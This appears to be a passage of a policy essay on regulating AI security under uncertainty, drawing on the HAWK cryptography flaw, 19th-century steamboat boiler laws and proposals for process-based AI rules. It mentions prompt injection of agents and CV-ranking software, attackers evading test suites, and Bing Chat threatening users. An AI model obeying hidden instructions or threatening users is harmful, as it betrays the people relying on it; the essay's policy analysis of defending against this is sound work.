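AI helped find the flaw, but open review might have exposed it soon anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later that week.

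Even cryptographers don't wait for complete understanding before relying on a scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. Cryptographers trust a scheme largely because years of public attempts to break it have failed. Regulators could use the same method for some AI defences. A language model changes too often for a review lasting several years, but the software that restricts an agent's tools can stay the same when the model changes. Its developers could publish the design and pay people to attack it before any standard recommends it.

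While cryptographers were unsure about HAWK, NIST did not approve it and nobody relied on it. People often have cases like this in mind when they say that good standards take time. But AI companies sell their products while researchers are still unsure, and the uncertainty becomes a reason to postpone the rule. Following the cryptographers' example would mean postponing the product too, at least for uses where an attack could do serious harm.

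### Exploding boilers

Steam power is a closer comparison, because passengers were already travelling on steamboats when the US government began to study why their boilers exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, the House of Representatives considered a bill for an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers. The bill did not pass. A ban might have been a mistake, because up to 1832 explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people than those of high-pressure boilers.

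Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and that several other states passed similar laws. These laws applied only to travel within each state and achieved almost nothing.

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted applied science, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The Institute published its report for the Treasury in 1836.

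The team disproved some popular theories about boiler explosions. It proved that water in a boiler did not break down into oxygen and hydrogen, which many people believed then exploded. Its experiments also showed that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam reduced the pressure, and that more water reduced it further, whereas others had thought the pressure would rise suddenly. A rule based on either theory would have led engineers to guard against the wrong thing.

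Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Institute's study influenced the law, which required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. But the law did not specify which test inspectors should use, and Langlois and colleagues call its inspection system "rather toothless". Few people on the rivers knew about the experiments, because the Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies. Confusion about the causes of explosions continued until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

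The law of 1852 was much more specific. It required pressure gauges and a water-pressure test, and it capped the working pressure of a common size of boiler at 110 pounds per square inch. It also created a federal inspection service and introduced licences for engineers. The experiments had led to advice on gauges, iron quality and alloys that melt when a boiler overheats, and the law dealt with all three. Not every remedy succeeded. Bernhardt's thesis *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) studies a controversial safety device that the Treasury introduced under the act, and its subtitle includes the phrase "failure of scientific technology".

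This table shows totals of the yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one person, passenger or crew, travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1844 | 48 | 366 | 9.9 | 76 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 |
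| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but that the 1838 law did not. They also argue that boats had been getting safer all along, and that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. The table only partly supports that argument. In the years before the 1852 law, the explosion rate was falling slowly and the death rate had risen. Afterwards both fell by more than 70 per cent. But the 10,000 reports, better gauges and a new type of pump all arrived at about the same time as the law, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the law caused.

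About 1,560 people died in these explosions from 1839 to 1852. If travel had been as safe per mile as it was in the following eight years, about 470 would have died. The difference of nearly 1,100 is a rough estimate of how many deaths the delay caused. It is probably too high, because some of the equipment that made boats safer became practical only around 1850.

Congress could have acted on steamboat explosions sooner, without all the science. Most explosions happened at or near docks. A boat's engine drove its water pumps, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning and the water level in the boiler fell. Engineers did not know why low water was dangerous, but they knew that explosions tended to follow it. An 1832 bill would have prohibited crews from building up steam at a stop without enough water, but Congress rejected it and did not pass an effective law for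 another twenty years.

Nancy Leveson's article on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), offers more support for waiting. Public pressure led manufacturers to add safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt in an overheated boiler, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler and misjudged the operators' skill and the conditions in which people would use the engines. A chatbot filter could fail for similar reasons if the company adding it does not know how attackers will get around it.

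But Leveson also writes that engineers did not understand the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century. The 1852 law therefore worked before the theory was complete. Its drafters needed to know which practices prevented explosions, and they had learned enough about that from experiments and experience.

Legislators today have to account for attackers, who look for ways around prompt-injection tests and can make a set of them useless in a few months. Congress did not have this problem with boilers in 1852, so the pressure test remained useful for years.

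### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for more evidence can continue indefinitely. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with that effort, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

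"Always" goes too far. The 1824 bill shows that legislators can aim at the wrong target when they know too little. A bad motive also doesn't make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues criticise the seventeen researchers because five of them had industry affiliations that the article did not list. Readers should know about these affiliations, but critics still need to answer the article's claims.

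A stronger objection is that the existing evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, because doing so was not in its interest. Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can count how often a model obeys a hidden instruction, but an applicant who misses out on a job because someone else manipulated the ranking may never find out. If legislators act only on the available evidence, they will tend to neglect harms that companies conceal or that researchers find hard to measure.

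Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules about what developers may do with their systems from "process" rules about how developers do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information.

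Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules. Developers of the most advanced models would, for example, register them, have outsiders assess their risks, document their security measures and report serious incidents. Regulators would receive the full documents and the public would get redacted copies. Courts could compare a developer's records with its competitors', which none of the seven jurisdictions the researchers examined allowed in February 2025. Such comparisons would partly supply the standard of care that was missing in 2018.

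They argue that documentation has to be compulsory because companies have good reason not to write their problems down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a dangerous design may help somebody sue the company later, so a company that records nothing is safer in court even though its product is more dangerous.

Developers may object that these duties are a burden, or that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that a legislature would adopt stricter rules only if the information persuaded it to, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The second reply is convincing. The first is convincing for a leading developer, but a ten-person company selling software that ranks CVs has made no such promises and has no compliance department.

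California has already partly taken this approach. Governor Newsom, who thought the evidence too thin to support SB 1047, vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which would produce more evidence through its duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

### Practices that companies already know

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford cyber policy programme held a workshop for experts from industry, universities and government. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, concludes that many barriers to secure AI are social and cultural, not technical. Researchers and companies tend to count small performance gains as progress and to treat security as secondary. One participant said that adding a machine-learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds.

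The report gives an example of a choice that is easier to make early. Image classifiers usually start by shrinking pictures to a standard size. By default, most machine-learning libraries did this with a method that attackers could exploit, although safer methods were available. A developer could switch methods easily before training, but switching afterwards could mean substantial retraining. Recommending the safer method requires no new theorem, and every model developers train before they get that advice makes the problem harder to fix.

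Companies also knew little about attacks on other companies. Workshop participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help, but they had no trusted place to share this information. As of September 2022, the organisers knew of only one entry about a machine-learning model in the US vulnerability database. Researchers had already demonstrated major flaws in many models, so the low count reflects poor reporting more than good security.

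These findings suggest that governments could require some known practices now. Most of the workshop's recommendations, however, were voluntary, and participants thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI vulnerabilities because "our understanding of the law is still too immature". But the report did recommend that US agencies write concrete guidance on minimum security standards and that developers of high-risk systems tell people when those systems are making decisions about them.

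The report's cultural explanation has limits. The report also says that technical knowledge was low and that nobody knew whether a general defence against several kinds of attack was possible. A company with an excellent security culture can choose safe software, keep logs and train its staff, but its language model may still follow a hidden instruction.

### Duties now and numbers later

A reasonable middle position would require what companies can already do and add numerical pass marks only when somebody knows how to measure the result. The timing would depend on the product:

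| Product | What a rule could require now | When a pass mark makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that looks for tumours | Records of training data; a stated accuracy under small digital changes | Now, for those changes only |
| Agent that reads email and makes payments | No unrestricted payments after it reads strangers' text; logs; incident reports | Once testers agree how long and how hard to attack |
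| Software that ranks CVs | Attack tests with the number of attempts disclosed; human review of low-ranked applicants | Perhaps never for hidden text in general |

The law would set a date for reviewing each missing pass mark. The regulator would then have to adopt a number or publish its reasons for not doing so. Without a date, a temporary gap could easily become permanent, because the companies that benefit from it would have no reason to help close it.

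Governments would also pay for research. The workshop report notes that, by some counts, work on attacks against machine learning made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research, and that much of it assumed unrealistic attackers. Companies may underinvest in security research, partly because competitors can use a published defence for free. The report recommends public money for open-source defensive tools and for test beds where developers can try their models against known attacks, and gives NIST's long-running tests of face-recognition software as an example. Governments should also budget for telling developers about the results. Much of the problem with boilers between 1836 and 1849 was that few of the people who ran them had read the research.

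### Where this position is weak

A duty to follow a process can be as ineffective as a duty to achieve a result nobody can measure. The 1838 law required regular inspections, but inspectors had no set test, so a certificate was little evidence of a boiler's condition. A modern law that made companies "assess" prompt injection without saying how would have the same fault. Reporting duties are less prone to this problem than certification duties, because a report that an attacker stole 5,000 emails is useful even if nobody knows how to prevent the next theft.

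Reports can also mislead. Explosions on western steamboats rose from an average of 8 a year from 1839 to 1844 to about 13 a year from 1845 to 1852, but the rate per mile fell slightly because traffic grew even faster. Historians learned this only when they estimated the traffic more than a century later. A regulator that receives twice as many reports of hijacked agents needs to know whether agents also read twice as many messages. Companies should therefore report how much their products are used, as well as what went wrong.

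The companies that look hardest for attacks will also have the most to report. If regulators or customers punish them for it, other companies will learn not to look. The workshop report suggests protecting the information that companies share, while Casper and colleagues want documents that the public can read and courts can use. The same document cannot be both protected and public. Regulators could agree not to use prompt reports of attacks and near misses when setting fines, but still penalise companies that kept no logs or failed to report. If the protection also applied to victims' legal claims, victims would lose some evidence against companies that reported honestly.

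Somebody must also decide when a measuring method is good enough to base a pass mark on. Researchers can always find shortcomings in a test, and companies can pay for more studies of them. A review date forces a decision but doesn't ensure a good one, and governments often move their own deadlines, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk systems. The best protection is probably to specify what happens if the regulator misses the date. For example, a deliberately strict interim pass mark could take effect, which would give companies a reason to help develop a better one.

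The most serious weakness of this approach is that people remain exposed while regulators collect reports and researchers look for methods. Steamboat passengers kept dying in boiler explosions while the knowledge behind the 1852 law was being gathered. That risk may be tolerable for hidden text in a CV if a person reviews the results, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that controls a hospital's equipment. For such an agent, the regulator could follow NIST's approach to signature schemes and keep the product out of use until outsiders have had a fair chance to break it. This would delay some useful products, and some patients would be worse off as a result.
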